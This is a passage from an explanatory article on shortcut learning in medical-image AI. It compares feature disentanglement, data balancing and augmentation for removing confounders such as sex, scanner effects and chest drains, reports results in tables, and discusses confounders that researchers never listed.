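A patient's sex has no outline to paint over. *Feature disentanglement* leaves the image alone and acts on the embedding. The developer splits the embedding into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the confounder, and trains the network to predict each from its own part. A penalty D discourages the two parts from sharing information:

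$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,D(z_1, z_2)$$

Augmentation requires knowing how to alter a confounder in an image, while disentanglement instead requires training images labelled for the confounder.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, from February 2026, Sarah Müller and Philipp Berens compared three such penalties:

- *Distance correlation* checks whether images that are far apart in one part of the embedding also tend to be far apart in the other.
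- *Mutual information* is the measure that G-AUDIT applies to attributes and labels. Here a second network estimates it by comparing genuine pairs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ with shuffled ones.
- *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how differently the values in the two parts are distributed.

They also tried adversarial training on an undivided embedding, and balancing the data by repeating images from the rare combinations of diagnosis and confounder.

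There were three tasks, each with one confounder. On handwritten digits, the model had to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was the thickness of the pen stroke. On CheXpert X-rays, the task was to detect pleural effusion, and the confounder was sex. On retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and the confounder was an artificial filter that imitated a scanner's effect. In training, the confounder matched the label 95% of the time. These are the AUROCs on test images where the link was reversed:

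| Method | Digits | Digits, balanced | Effusion | Effusion, balanced | Drusen | Drusen, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMD | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

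Balancing alone produced most of the improvement. Müller and Berens recommend combining it with distance correlation, but the combination clearly beat balancing alone only on the retinal scans, where the score for balancing alone varied a lot between training runs. For effusion, the difference between 0.84 and 0.85 is well within the variation between runs.

Adding balancing to the distance-correlation penalty raised its score on the X-rays from 0.49 to 0.85. Balancing probably helped because the penalty conflicts with the task when the data are unbalanced. If most patients with an effusion are of one sex, even a perfect summary of the diagnosis is correlated with sex, so the penalty discourages accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information penalty did well without balancing and gained nothing from it. The mutual-information penalty took 52 minutes on the X-rays,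 compared with three for distance correlation with balancing.

MMD did worst, possibly because it measures whether the two parts have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. It would be zero even if both parts were identical copies of the confounder. On the digits, after training with MMD and balancing, the confounder could still be read from the diagnosis part 98% of the time.

The table has another example of a model encoding information it doesn't use. After plain balancing, sex could be predicted from the diagnosis part of the X-ray model's embedding with 67% accuracy. Adding distance correlation reduced this to 54%, close to guessing, but hardly changed the AUROC on reversed data.

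Müller and Berens then varied how strongly the confounder was correlated with the label in the training data. On the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the correlation exceeded 85%. At 95%, most methods gained 5 to 10 points of AUROC, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On the retinal scans, gains began at about 90% to 93% and reached 40 to 50 points. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. So a fairly moderate correlation can create a shortcut when the disease is hard to see and the confounder is easy to see. Such correlations are common in ordinary clinical data.

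### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Each of those tasks had a single deliberate confounder. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of having more than one, using everyday images. They built a set of pictures in which a model had to tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time.

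One of the methods they tried balances the data by discarding images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when one or both cues pointed to the wrong answer:

| Training data | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced for background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced for object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
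| Balanced for both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing the training data for one cue corrected for that cue but made the other cue's effect three to four times as large. Some of this may be due to the smaller training set, since balancing for one cue this way keeps only about 10% of the images. Balancing for both keeps about 1%, and accuracy on the original mix fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. Another method that used labels for both cues kept accuracy at 89.0%, with no loss above about two points, so the large drop in accuracy isn't inevitable.

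Augmentation had a similar but weaker side effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, where Li and colleagues studied three shortcuts: background, texture and a watermark. Many training pictures of cardboard cartons carry a watermark, and adding one to test pictures raised an ordinary model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training on images with altered textures or altered backgrounds increased this gain to 36 points. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the extra six points amount to three pictures. More data didn't remove the shortcut either: a foundation model trained on two billion images still gained 16 points from the watermark.

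Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers an explanation. In a simple linear model, each cue casts a vote whose weight depends on how strongly training favours it. Suppose a pneumothorax model gives the edge of the lung 4 votes, a drain 6, and signs that the X-ray came from a hospital ward 3. (The numbers are invented.) A cue that points away from pneumothorax counts as negative. For patients who have a pneumothorax and no drain, the totals are:

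| Shortcut removed | Patient on the ward | Patient elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 − 6 + 3 = 1 | 4 − 6 − 3 = −5 |
| Ward | 4 − 6 = −2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Drain | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The model detects the pneumothorax when the total is positive. Removing the ward shortcut makes it miss a patient it used to detect, because the ward shortcut had been cancelling out the drain shortcut, which the model still relies on as much as before. Removing the drain shortcut lets the model detect both patients, because the lung's contribution then outweighs what is left. In Alavi's model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it harms some groups.

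Experiments with real networks largely support this. Alavi put birds on misleading backgrounds and added misleading watermarks. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when the watermark was randomised too. In another experiment, pictures of cats and dogs contained eight artificial shortcuts. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the remaining shortcuts were misleading. A developer who tested only the removed shortcuts would miss this drop.

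Alavi also tested flawed edits, which replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the label. When the training edits randomised only the background, making 5% of them flawed lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. An image editor that occasionally erases the disease could therefore undo much of the benefit of removing a device.

### Several known confounders in medical images

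Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual-information penalty to several confounders. The embedding has one part for the diagnosis and one for each confounder, and a single penalty separates the diagnosis from all the others together. They tested it on three tasks. One was to tell younger from older adults in brain MRI, with sex and the source dataset as confounders. Another was to detect pleural effusion on X-rays, with sex and age as confounders. The last used the same X-ray task but strengthened only the link with sex, leaving age and other lung diseases at their natural frequencies. Accuracy on test images with the links reversed was:

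| Task | Confounders | Ordinary training | Balancing | MIMM-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, brain MRI | 2 | 27.2% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| Effusion, X-ray | 2 | 42.6% | 70.3% | 70.4% |
| Effusion, X-ray | 3 | 57.4% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

An earlier version that handled one confounder at a time reached only 45.7% on the brain scans, as expected if the model could still use the other confounder. The case for MIMM-X over balancing is weaker, because the two are almost level in the table and balancing did better on brain scans with no link (87.3% against 82.6%). Fay and colleagues point out that balancing repeated enough images to more than triple the training set. This repetition grows quickly with the number of combinations, so a single penalty might be more useful with ten confounders than with two, but they tested no more than three.

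### Confounders missing from the list

All these methods start from something the researchers already knew:

| Study | Confounders handled at once | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 1 | Outlines of the patches |
| Pérez-García and colleagues | 1 in the pneumothorax test | Outlines of the disease and the drain |
| Müller and Berens | 1 | A confounder label for the training images |
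| Li and colleagues | 2 (cars) or 3 (ImageNet) | Labels, or a way to alter each cue |
| Fay and colleagues | 2 or 3 | A label for each confounder |

None of these studies tested whether its medical models had started using an unlisted confounder. Nauta and colleagues found a candidate by accident when inpainting covered ruler marks in a few images and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant moles, so a model trained without coloured patches could still be using the rulers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes more generally that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts.

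Software may be able to suggest some of the missing entries. Alavi's program compares images a model gets wrong with images it confidently gets right, describes the differences in words, and tests each suggestion by editing images. It correctly identified both shortcuts in the car pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.0% to 94.1% when the program could choose from ready-made edits, and to 72.0% when it generated the edits itself. On a set of celebrity faces, the generated edits didn't help.

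These were everyday photographs, in which a caption would usually mention the shortcut. A program of this kind might well notice rulers in skin images, but it would probably have more trouble with the differences in sharpness and contrast between the pooled COVID-19 collections, which are hard to describe and affect the whole X-ray.
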